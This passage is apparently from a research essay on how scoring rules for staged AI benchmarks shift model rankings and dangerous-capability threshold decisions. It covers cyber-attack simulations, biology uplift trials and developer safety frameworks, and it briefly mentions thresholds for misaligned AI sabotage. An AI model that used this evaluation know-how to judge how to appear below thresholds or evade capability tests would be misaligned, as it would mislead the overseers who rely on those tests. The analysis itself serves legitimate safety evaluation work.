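Seed solved 17 main problems, but only six problems in the benchmark were free of these defects, so at least 11 of its successes came on problems with a defect. A model passes such a problem if it happens to choose the same convention as the reference answer. The original ranking therefore partly measured how well models guessed unstated conventions.

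A test that fails every model can still change a ranking. Suppose the test for the first stage in the X, Y and Z example rejected everything. The follow-through scores would fall to 0.68 for X, 0.58 for Y and 0.56 for Z. X would now lead on its own, because every model would fail the one stage where X is weak. Under gating or all-or-nothing scoring, all three models would score 0.

Correcting the defects raised every model's subproblem score by 29 to 40 percentage points and its main-problem score by 53 to 70. Kimi fell from first to tenth on subproblems, and Seed fell from first to sixth on main problems. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads on both, and the same three models are the top three under either rule.

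The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.55 on the original version and 0.83 on the corrected one. For each score, the correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.31, so repairing the tests reordered the models more than switching rules did. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the repairs, because both rules scored the same runs, while the original and corrected versions needed separate runs, whose results also differed by chance.

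### Whose earlier code the models used

Interpreting the subproblem scores requires knowing whether the models built on their own earlier code or on the scientists' gold code. Hu and colleagues write in their protocol description that a later step may call the reference functions of earlier steps, which sounds like gold-input testing.

The rest of their account suggests otherwise, since they say that a defective early step affects every later one and they traced later failures to the step where those failures began. They mention injecting gold code only for subproblems that the official version skips. Their public data release, *SciCode Verified* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), contains prompts and the values that correct code should return, but its field for a complete solution is empty. The scores therefore almost certainly come from models using their own earlier code, which makes the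 subproblem score a form of answer-key partial credit. An ambiguous prompt early in a problem could then make a model fail a later subproblem whose own test was sound.

The scores in the table also come from runs where models received background notes written by scientists. Tian and colleagues' standard setup withholds these notes, as does the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark by default. Including the notes can change a ranking. On the corrected problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved six more main problems than Claude Opus 4.8 when both models had the notes and four fewer when neither did.

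### Are the rank changes just noise?

Many of the rank differences are too small to trust, because each main problem is worth 1.6 percentage points and nearly all the scores come from a single run. On the corrected version, for example, only three main problems separate fifth place from tenth. Only the corrected scores for the two DeepSeek preview models are averages of three runs.

Seed's original lead over Kimi was also three main problems. That lead would be the strongest evidence for Seed if Seed had solved everything Kimi solved and three more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that the same model solved all three problems on which they differed. Kimi's 24-subproblem lead over Seed is harder to attribute to chance, but Kimi led second-placed Muse Spark 1.1 by only one subproblem.

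The evidence for some of the changes after correction is stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving two fewer main problems than Seed to solving eight more. If the models were equally good, a gap as large as eight would occur in about 1% to 10% of comparisons, depending on how many problems only Seed solved. That is suggestive, but this pair stands out partly because there were many pairs to choose from.

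Re-marking old code is a better way to measure the effect of the faulty tests, because it involves no new runs. Hu and colleagues applied the corrected tests to the code that six of the models had written for the original version. Before the re-marking, Opus 4.8 led these six with 16 main problems solved, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 13. Afterwards, GPT-5.5 had 25 and Opus had 20. Luck in writing the code can't explain the reversal, since the code was the same. However, 16 subproblems had changed their input or output formats, and old code could fail them for that reason alone. A lead of five problems is also weak evidence of how the two models would compare on new problems.

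For the four models with comparable figures, re-marking accounted for 20% to 35% of the gain in subproblems. The rest came from clearer prompts and fresh attempts, whose effects the experiment can't separate. Hu and colleagues maintain that the problems are as hard as before, but they did all the reviewing themselves. They also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient. The corrected scores are probably much more accurate, though an outside review would make that more certain.

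### Four leaders on one set of banking tasks

Judges and repeated attempts can also change a ranking. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in simulated banks. In half of the tasks, a simulated manager gives the agent information, approves payments and changes instructions.

Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1, with partial credit, but failing any mandatory requirement sets the reward to 0. One Gemini attempt scored 0 because it transferred $51,800 about three minutes before the manager approved that amount. An attempt fully passes only if everything is right. GPT-6.1 Sol was the main judge, and Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same attempts again. The table covers the 25 tasks with the simulated manager, and its last three columns use the main judge's marks.

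| Model | Mean reward, Sol as judge | Mean reward, Opus as judge | Full passes, of 200 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 | 88 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 | 73 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 | 85 | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.422 | 73 | 22 | 0 |

Every model leads at least one column. Opus has the highest mean reward when Sol is the judge, but Gemini is ahead by 0.005 when Opus is the judge. Opus has the most full passes under both judges. Sol repeats its successes most reliably. Grok solves the widest range of tasks but never passes one on all eight attempts.

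The choice of judge affected full passes less than it affected mean reward. Across the four models, Opus as judge awarded about 22 more points of reward in total than the other judge did, where a full pass is worth one point. The two judges disagreed about a full pass in only about 11 of the 800 attempts, so at least half of the extra reward must have gone to attempts that neither judge gave a full pass. This is probably because one judge passed a mandatory requirement that the other failed, which raised the reward from 0 to the partial credit earned by the rest of the work.

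None of these leads is secure, because Rupawalla found the differences between models on these 25 tasks inconclusive, and Opus's lead over Sol in full passes is three attempts out of 200. On the 25 tasks without the manager, Sol led on both mean reward and full passes. Second place still depended on the rule, because Gemini had a higher mean reward than Opus (0.513 against 0.438) but fewer full passes (77 against 84). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 of its attempts on those tasks, and Opus in four.

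An all-rounder can also come out ahead in one of the tasks with the manager. The agent has to settle the sale of a truck, divide the remaining money as the customer wants, and tell the customer accurately whether the bank has released the title.

| Model | Divided the money correctly | Reported the title accurately | Passed the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
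| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Opus and Gemini have better averages than Grok on the two parts, but Grok passed the whole task most often. The task also had other requirements, and eight attempts are too few to show that Grok is better at the task.

### A partial score below the pass rate

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports some partial scores that are lower than the all-or-nothing scores for the same runs, which should never happen. The paper tests seven models on 105 scenes in a physics simulator, where a model has to take measurements before it answers. GLM-5 passed 45.2% of the scenes under the paper's "strict" rule but averaged 0.351 on a scale that gives credit for each part of an answer.

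The reported explanation is that GLM-5 often got the final value right while missing intermediate ones. If so, the strict rule can pass an answer with missing parts. It accepts any answer contained in the reference answer, and the reference for one scene is a list of four numbers, so a model that gave only the last number could pass while earning a quarter of the partial credit. The strict score would then be closer to a check of the final value than to all-or-nothing scoring.

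DeepSeek R1, Kimi K-2.5 and Qwen 3.5 also have partial scores below their pass rates. Claude Opus 4.7 has a partial score above its pass rate, and it rises from sixth on the strict score to third on the partial one. We can't tell how much of that rise comes from partial credit and how much from the matching rule.

Some of the scenes also have faulty answers or settings. In one, the question is which of two ropes is under more tension. GLM-5 chose the right rope, but the reference answer was the number of the weight hanging from it. In another, the friction setting was wrong, and the block that should have slid less went 40 times as far. Kimi reported what it had measured and was marked wrong. Chan and colleagues list both cases among the models' errors, but in the second, a model gets credit for ignoring the experiment.

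### Reporting results that others can re-score

Evaluators help readers most by publishing the result of every stage in every run, before any scoring rule is applied. Readers can then apply their own weights and gates if they also know which stages depend on which. An average alone would not show that X and Y fail at opposite ends of a task.

Readers can use those results to check whether a lead depends on the scoring rule. For each stage, they can count the runs that passed that stage and all earlier ones. If one model has the higher count at every stage, it also leads under all-or-nothing scoring and under a gate that stops at the first failure, whatever the weights. The navigation agent was ahead of the fixed chain at every stage. Neither X nor Z is ahead throughout, because Z leads at the first three stages and X leads at the fourth. Follow-through credit needs a separate check, because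 scores under that rule also depend on what the models do after a mistake.

The report should also state where each stage's input came from, what help the model received, and which version of the evaluation software produced the score. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that scores on this software benchmark improved significantly after an update to its version of the test. If an evaluator leaves tasks out, it helps to say how much they could change the score. Epoch AI calculated that the 16 tasks it excluded could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

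When two models score close together, the number of tasks that only one of them solved is more informative than their percentages. If an AI judge did the marking, a second judge's scores should also appear under each rule, because a model may keep its lead with the second judge under one rule but lose it under another.

Evaluators should also keep the models' original outputs. If a test turns out to be faulty, they can rescore those outputs and see which rankings change before paying for new runs.

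## Which rule fits a dangerous-capability threshold

When developers use a staged test to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, they have to determine whether that model has crossed a threshold. A scoring rule can rank every model sensibly and still misclassify this one, because the threshold may concern something the rule doesn't measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds in published safety frameworks. Some of these thresholds describe an AI system that carries out a whole operation alone. Others describe uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with the system's help.

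### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that abilities at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while those at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI still sorted its tests by these levels in the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026.

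The table paraphrases four thresholds. The first three come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version effective from July, and the fourth comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Who carries out the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | People |
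| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Let a well-resourced team do work, from design to use, that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | People |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | The system, or both |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber ability | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal | The system |

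The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also contained both kinds, with levels for uplift in biological and cyber attacks and another for fully automating a research team's work. Anthropic has a further threshold for misaligned systems that could carry out sabotage. That threshold depends partly on how much access and trust people give the system, which no test of skill can measure.

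Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold and OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold both use the phrase "end-to-end", but in Anthropic's a team completes the work using the model, while in OpenAI's the model completes it. A test that scores only whether the model can finish without human help would therefore be the wrong test for Anthropic's threshold.

None of the four definitions specifies a test or a success rate. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The people who run the tests therefore have to choose the scoring rule.

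### When the system must act alone

OpenAI's Critical threshold does not allow a person to repair a failed stage. If a model finds a flaw in a power company's software but can't exploit it, the attack stops there. End-to-end success is therefore the right measure, and evaluators have to get it from complete runs. Constantin (2026) reports a result of this kind in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. With safeguards off, the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test.

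The definition does not specify how often the model must succeed. An attacker may need only one success, so pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts) suits this threshold better than pass^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent and the failures don't alert the target.

Rare successes are hard to observe, though. A model that fails all 12 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 22%. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to address this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided difficult tasks into milestones, tested the agent at each one, and combined the success rates into an estimate for the whole task. They also had human experts help the agent where it struggled, for example by choosing among its proposed actions, and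 estimated its unaided success rate from how much help it needed.

Højmark and colleagues found that the milestone estimates were too low, and the estimates based on expert help were lower still. In a safety test, underestimates are more worrying than overestimates. Milestones can still give early warning when only one stage stops a model.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is partly about a system acting alone, but a model doesn't have to pass an end-to-end test for the company to reach it. METR (2026) judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic still announced in a securities filing in November that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. Under its definition, an expected doubling in the pace of progress is enough.

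### When people can do some of the stages

A threshold that requires automation can miss the danger from a model that makes people much more capable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this objection to OpenAI's High threshold for cyber ability, which uses the word "automating".

Suppose a person wants to carry out a four-stage operation and is good at every stage except the second. Two models are available, and the person lets a model do any stage that it does better. Assume the stages are independent and the person knows who is better at each.

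| | Success rate at each stage | Average | Finishes alone | Finishes with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.69 | 3.6% | – |
| Model A | 0.05, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4% | 58% |
| Model B | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.73 | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Model B scores higher than Model A under all-or-nothing scoring and under a gate that stops at the first failure. It would also have the higher average under follow-through credit if the models worked equally well from wrong inputs. But Model A is far more dangerous in this person's hands, because it is good at the one stage the person can't do.

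Model A's all-or-nothing score of 0.4% would be falsely reassuring. So would its gate score of about 3%, which is low because most of its runs fail at the first stage. Model B's follow-through score of 0.73 would overstate the danger, because the model adds almost nothing to what the person could already do when neither can complete the second stage. No single score for a model working alone can show this difference, so the evaluator needs the results for each stage and a realistic account of what the people involved can do.

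It also matters whether those people can spot a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes red-teaming exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model's errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch these errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

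The two weapons thresholds therefore need different tests, even for the same model. A specialist would probably correct a wrong result before the model used it, so gold-input testing is a better measure of what the specialist gains than follow-through credit is. A novice might miss the error, which could then ruin every later step. For novices, the most direct test is to apply all-or-nothing scoring to the person and the model together, by counting how many novices with the model complete the whole task and comparing them with a group that doesn't have it.

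Anthropic's tabletop exercise came close to this kind of test for experts. PhD-level biologists, paired with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three included general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But the specialists' knowledge still added something, because they noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

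A later exercise with Mythos 5.2 shows why evaluators shouldn't equate saving time with completing an operation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saved people a lot of work on plans that probably wouldn't succeed. Mowshowitz agreed that it hadn't crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what number would have changed the decision.

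### How system cards score staged tests

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives numbers for several automated tests related to the known-weapons threshold. A result above the cut-off counts as "notable" but does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold.

| Test | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | End-to-end score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Average score of human experts, 0.221 | 0.58 |
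| Designing DNA that evades screening, "low concern" level | All 5 criteria for all 10 target viruses, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 of 10 |

The card's description of the virology tasks omits how the stages combine into the end-to-end score and refers readers to earlier cards for details. The rule could greatly change what a score of 0.81 means. Suppose a task has five equally hard, independent stages. A model with an average stage score of 0.81 would complete all five in only about 35% of runs, whereas a model that completes all five in 81% of runs would pass each stage about 96% of the time. One result is only 0.01 above the cut-off, so even a small change to the rule could put it below.

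The DNA test has a clearer but very strict rule. A model must meet all five criteria for all ten viruses, which makes 50 checks. A model that passed each check 95% of the time, independently, would pass all 50 only about 8% of the time, although it would succeed with any particular virus about 77% of the time. A malicious user would presumably need only one virus. The rule therefore measures how consistently a model succeeds across viruses and is a poor measure of whether it could succeed once.

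Averaging the five criteria wouldn't solve the problem. Every model Anthropic compared got full marks on two of them, so each would score at least 0.4 from criteria that don't distinguish the models. Anthropic also warns that the automatic marking may reject valid designs and pass some that wouldn't work. It plans to drop the test from future cards because it doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the designs would be viable.

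Anthropic's human red-teaming scores uplift and feasibility on separate scales. Uplift runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Feasibility runs from 0, for fundamental errors in several steps, to 3, for a credible plan from beginning to end. Separate scales make sense because a model can help a lot with a plan that still fails. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for uplift. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With a panel that small, the choice of experts could matter more than the scoring rule.

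### Ruling out a danger by testing a prerequisite

Showing that a model lacks one necessary skill is often easier than testing a whole operation. If the model lacks a skill the operation requires, and nobody involved can supply it, the model can't make the operation possible. This is prerequisite gating applied to a safety decision, and it means evaluators don't need to test the later stages.

The argument fails if the skill isn't necessary or if someone else can provide it. A model that can't find unknown software flaws could still help attackers who use stolen passwords or buy a flaw. In the four-stage example, a test of the first stage would wrongly rule out Model A, because the person can already do that stage. A test of the second stage would correctly rule out Model B as a source of much uplift to that person, but Model B could still help someone who can do the second stage.

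Anthropic used an argument of this kind for the novel-weapons threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace a leading specialist because the model was weak at generating new ideas, had poor strategic and technical judgment, and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. The threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team could probably supply some of the strategy and catch some of the mistakes. The argument is more convincing for the rarest expertise, which the team lacks by definition.

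A model can also fall short of a threshold and still provide significant help. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Mythos 5, to be below the novel-weapons threshold while accepting that it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups.

Evaluators also need good evidence that the skill is missing, because a low score may only mean that they failed to elicit the model's full ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but questions one of the supporting tests, on predicting and designing RNA sequences. The review estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It also objects that the decision relied heavily on a few experts' judgment, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

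Ruling out a dangerous capability gets harder as models improve, because fewer of the skills it requires are clearly missing. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this in February when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold. It described the assessments as more subjective than it would like, and published a separate report on sabotage risk so that its safety case would not depend on them alone. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with Astra in August. After a few days of preliminary tests, it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability, so it tightened security and paused internal work that used the model but didn't meet the new requirements.

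### From benchmark scores to the probability of harm

Risk models offer another way to use stage results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that current frameworks set thresholds for what models can do and not for the risk itself. They break an attack into steps and ask experts to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at each one without AI. The experts then estimate how those probabilities would change if the attacker had a model with a given benchmark score. In its simplest form, the calculation is

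$$
\text{expected harm per year}=N\,a\,D\prod_i p_i
$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is how many attempts each makes per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attack, and *pᵢ* is the chance of succeeding at step *i* after succeeding at the earlier ones.

Suppose ten attackers each make one attempt a year, a success causes $50 million of damage, and the four steps have success rates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model raises the second rate from 0.1 to 0.4, expected harm rises to $40 million, even if the model can't do any other step and so scores zero on the complete attack. If it instead raises the last rate from 0.8 to 1, expected harm rises only to $12.5 million. Partly improving a bottleneck step can therefore add more expected harm than perfecting a step that attackers already find easy.

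The result depends on the experts knowing how the benchmark is scored. If they treated an end-to-end success rate as the chance of success at one step and multiplied it by the chances for the other steps, they would count failures at those steps twice and underestimate the risk. They would also have to repeat their estimates if the benchmark switched from all-or-nothing scoring to partial credit, since a score of 0.4 would mean something different.

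Murray and colleagues ask the experts for ranges as well as best guesses, and run simulations to see how the uncertainty affects the total. This reflects the uncertainty better than multiplying single numbers, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. They also mention work by Righetti and Halstead, who start closer to the final outcome. For example, they ask what would follow if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a complex virus. A trial of people using a model can estimate that share directly, without a separate guess for every step.

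### False reassurance and false alarm

Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than restricting a safe one. If it is 99 times as bad, developers should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Supporters of stage scores conclude that evaluators should look for any stage at which a model might give people something they lack, even if the model rarely finishes the whole task.

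Those who prefer strict scores can accept this reasoning and still object to partial credit. Many stages of a dangerous operation are ordinary work, such as summarising papers or planning deliveries, and a model can earn points on them without making an attack any more likely. If every new model crosses the threshold, developers may stop taking it seriously, and researchers with legitimate projects lose access to useful models. Strict scorers can also add caution simply by lowering the cut-off. For example, a developer could act when a model completes 5% of full operations rather than half.

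This works well for systems that act alone, if there are enough runs to detect a 5% rate, but less well for uplift. Model A finishes the four-stage operation alone only 0.4% of the time, so a cut-off low enough to flag it would also flag the much less dangerous Model B. And because all-or-nothing scores can climb quickly, a developer who waits for the first complete success may have little time to prepare.

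Developers can limit the harm from a wrong decision by applying some safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people make known weapons, although it isn't certain that the model can. It also restricts some advanced biology research, even though it judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold. It chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity too, where its filters block some harmless requests.

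## Biology and cyber-attack tests scored in more than one way

In a 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a biology workflow than novices without it, but they seemed to get further. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out, without a teacher, how to do five laboratory tasks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

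The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The middle three are the core of a workflow for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

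### Four completions against five

The researchers registered an all-or-nothing main outcome before the trial, which required success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) achieved it. The table shows the results for each task, with counts calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | When participants could try it | Internet, of 76 | AI and internet, of 77 |
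|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | From the start | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | After measuring liquids | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | After measuring liquids | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a virus | After growing cells | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | After measuring liquids, from session 23 | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | – | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

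So few people finished that the comparison is very imprecise. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The rate they observed was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

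The tasks were only partly linked. Measuring liquids was a prerequisite for the other tasks, although participants could move on after meeting a looser standard than full success or after ten days of trying. They could then grow cells and assemble DNA in parallel. Producing the virus required success in growing cells but not in assembling DNA, because the researchers supplied the DNA, a form of gold-input testing. As a result, nobody carried out the whole workflow using only their own results.

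The gate helps explain the AI group's higher success rate in virus production. Among people who had succeeded in growing cells, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group went on to produce enough virus. About half of the AI group's lead therefore came from more of its members succeeding in growing cells. The rest might come from better work on the virus itself or from extra time, since the AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier on average. The whole lead could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

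People who succeeded at one core task were also more likely to succeed at the others. If success in assembling DNA had been unrelated to success in the other two core tasks, each group would have had about two full completions instead of four or five. Multiplying the separate success rates would have put the AI group slightly ahead on the core workflow (2.8% against 2.2%), when it was actually behind.

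### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Hardly anyone finished, so Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each step, except the final step of assembling DNA.

To estimate the effect on progress, they fitted a model of the cumulative type used in test theory. For each task, if *S* is the furthest step a person reached,

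$$
\log\frac{P(S\ge k)}{P(S<k)}=a_k+b\,x
$$

where *x* is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest, *aₖ* reflects how easy it is to reach step *k*, and *b* is the effect of AI. The probability that *b* is above zero, meaning that AI helped, ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. At the low end, that leaves about a one in five chance that AI did not help.

In the model, *b* is the same at every step of a task, so a lead in the early steps also raises the estimate for the later ones. The estimate for the DNA task therefore favours AI, even though fewer people in the AI group finished.

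The count of 21 out of 22 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the last step of a task also counts at every earlier step, and the same people attempted all four tasks. A result at least that good would occur about once in 180,000 tries only if each step were a separate coin toss. Eight of the 22 steps record only that someone started a task, made a first attempt or asked for materials, even the wrong ones. In the DNA task, the AI group made its first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates because the models often gave wrong advice.

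Each task also had an official milestone, but the one for virus production turned out not to be a prerequisite for success. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at that task but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without it. Gating success on the milestone would have removed most or all of the AI group's lead. The 22-step analysis used an easier intermediate mark for this task.

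### No more completions, but some progress

This trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices complete the core workflow, but it doesn't show that they failed to help either, because the interval includes both a large benefit and a large disadvantage.

The evidence for a modest benefit comes from combining the tasks. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core workflow, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the analysis gives 1.32 because it also uses results from tasks where the AI group did better.

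The clearest gain was in growing cells. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025, uncorrected for testing several tasks). But novices also found this core task the easiest. The AI group showed no sign of a higher success rate in assembling DNA, where more than four-fifths of each group failed. That failure matters more than a lead at 21 steps when judging whether AI removes the bottleneck in a dangerous project. The lead would matter more if the people who got further would have finished with a few extra weeks, but an eight-week trial can't show whether they would have.

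The trial's models are now well out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived more than halfway through it, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests novices on computer-based biology, which is quicker to repeat with new models but can't show whether people have the hands-on skills. Its 47 participants with a science or technical background typically did one task each, so it also can't show how many of them would succeed at a whole series.

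### Average steps and full completions in a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes both step counts and completions for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of Claude Mythos Preview.

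| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Shown only on a chart | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Shown only on a chart | 6 |

UK AISI and CAISI also report that the leading US models as a group averaged 28.5 steps, and that the most reliable publicly released models finished six and seven of their ten attempts.

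The two checkpoints show why a result should name the exact version of a model. Still, if they were equally good, a gap as large as three against six would occur in more than a third of such comparisons. Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, while the first never did. Because the first checkpoint got stuck in the office-computer part of that network and never reached the industrial systems, AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking them.

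### Gates built into the network

The network in The Last Ones enforces a gate, so the scoring doesn't need to add one. An agent that needs a password to reach the next machine can't continue with a wrong one, whereas it could still carry out later steps correctly using a wrong revenue total. The steps are largely sequential, according to TechInformed, so the number completed is close to the score under a gate that stops at the first failure. An average of 22 steps would score about 69% under that gate.

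An average combines completed runs with runs that got stuck. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed all 32 steps in three runs, so its other seven runs must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's 16. Most of its six-step lead over Opus came from the three completions. Kimi K3's nine unsuccessful runs averaged about 15 steps. A model would have the same overall average as Kimi K3 if it stopped at step 17 every time, though it would never complete an attack.

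The steps also take different amounts of work. TechInformed reports that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. If an expert would need four hours for the first 16 steps and 16 hours for the remaining 16, a run that stopped after step 16 would have completed 50% of the steps but only 20% of the work. Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2's average of 11 could therefore be a smaller achievement than the leading US models' lead of six and a half steps over the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

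Grouping the steps changes the score again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores progress on the same attack by nine milestones, which average three or four steps each. A run that stops just before a milestone gets no credit for the steps since the last one. The average scores also depend on the token budget, because models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

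Completions are easier to interpret, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Kimi K3's one success is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A security team with an independent 2% chance of catching the agent at each of the 32 steps would catch about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

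### A third of the points and no full successes

Kimi K3's results on a second test, ExploitBench, show a wider gap between partial and full success. The test gives a model a known flaw in browser software and measures how far the model gets toward using the flaw to take control. Kimi K3 scored 32% for its progress but did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

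Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones once. An evaluator who treated full success on ExploitBench as a prerequisite for any network attack would have wrongly ruled that out. The network in The Last Ones is deliberately vulnerable, and breaking into it evidently didn't require that skill. But the 32% alone would be a poor reason for alarm, because it could reflect coming close to taking control on a few tasks or only making a start on many.

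Partial credit is most useful when almost every run fails. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, tested ten fairly cheap models on ten security exercises. In each exercise, an agent tries to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. No agent captured the final flag in preliminary tests, so a pass-or-fail score would have given every model a zero.

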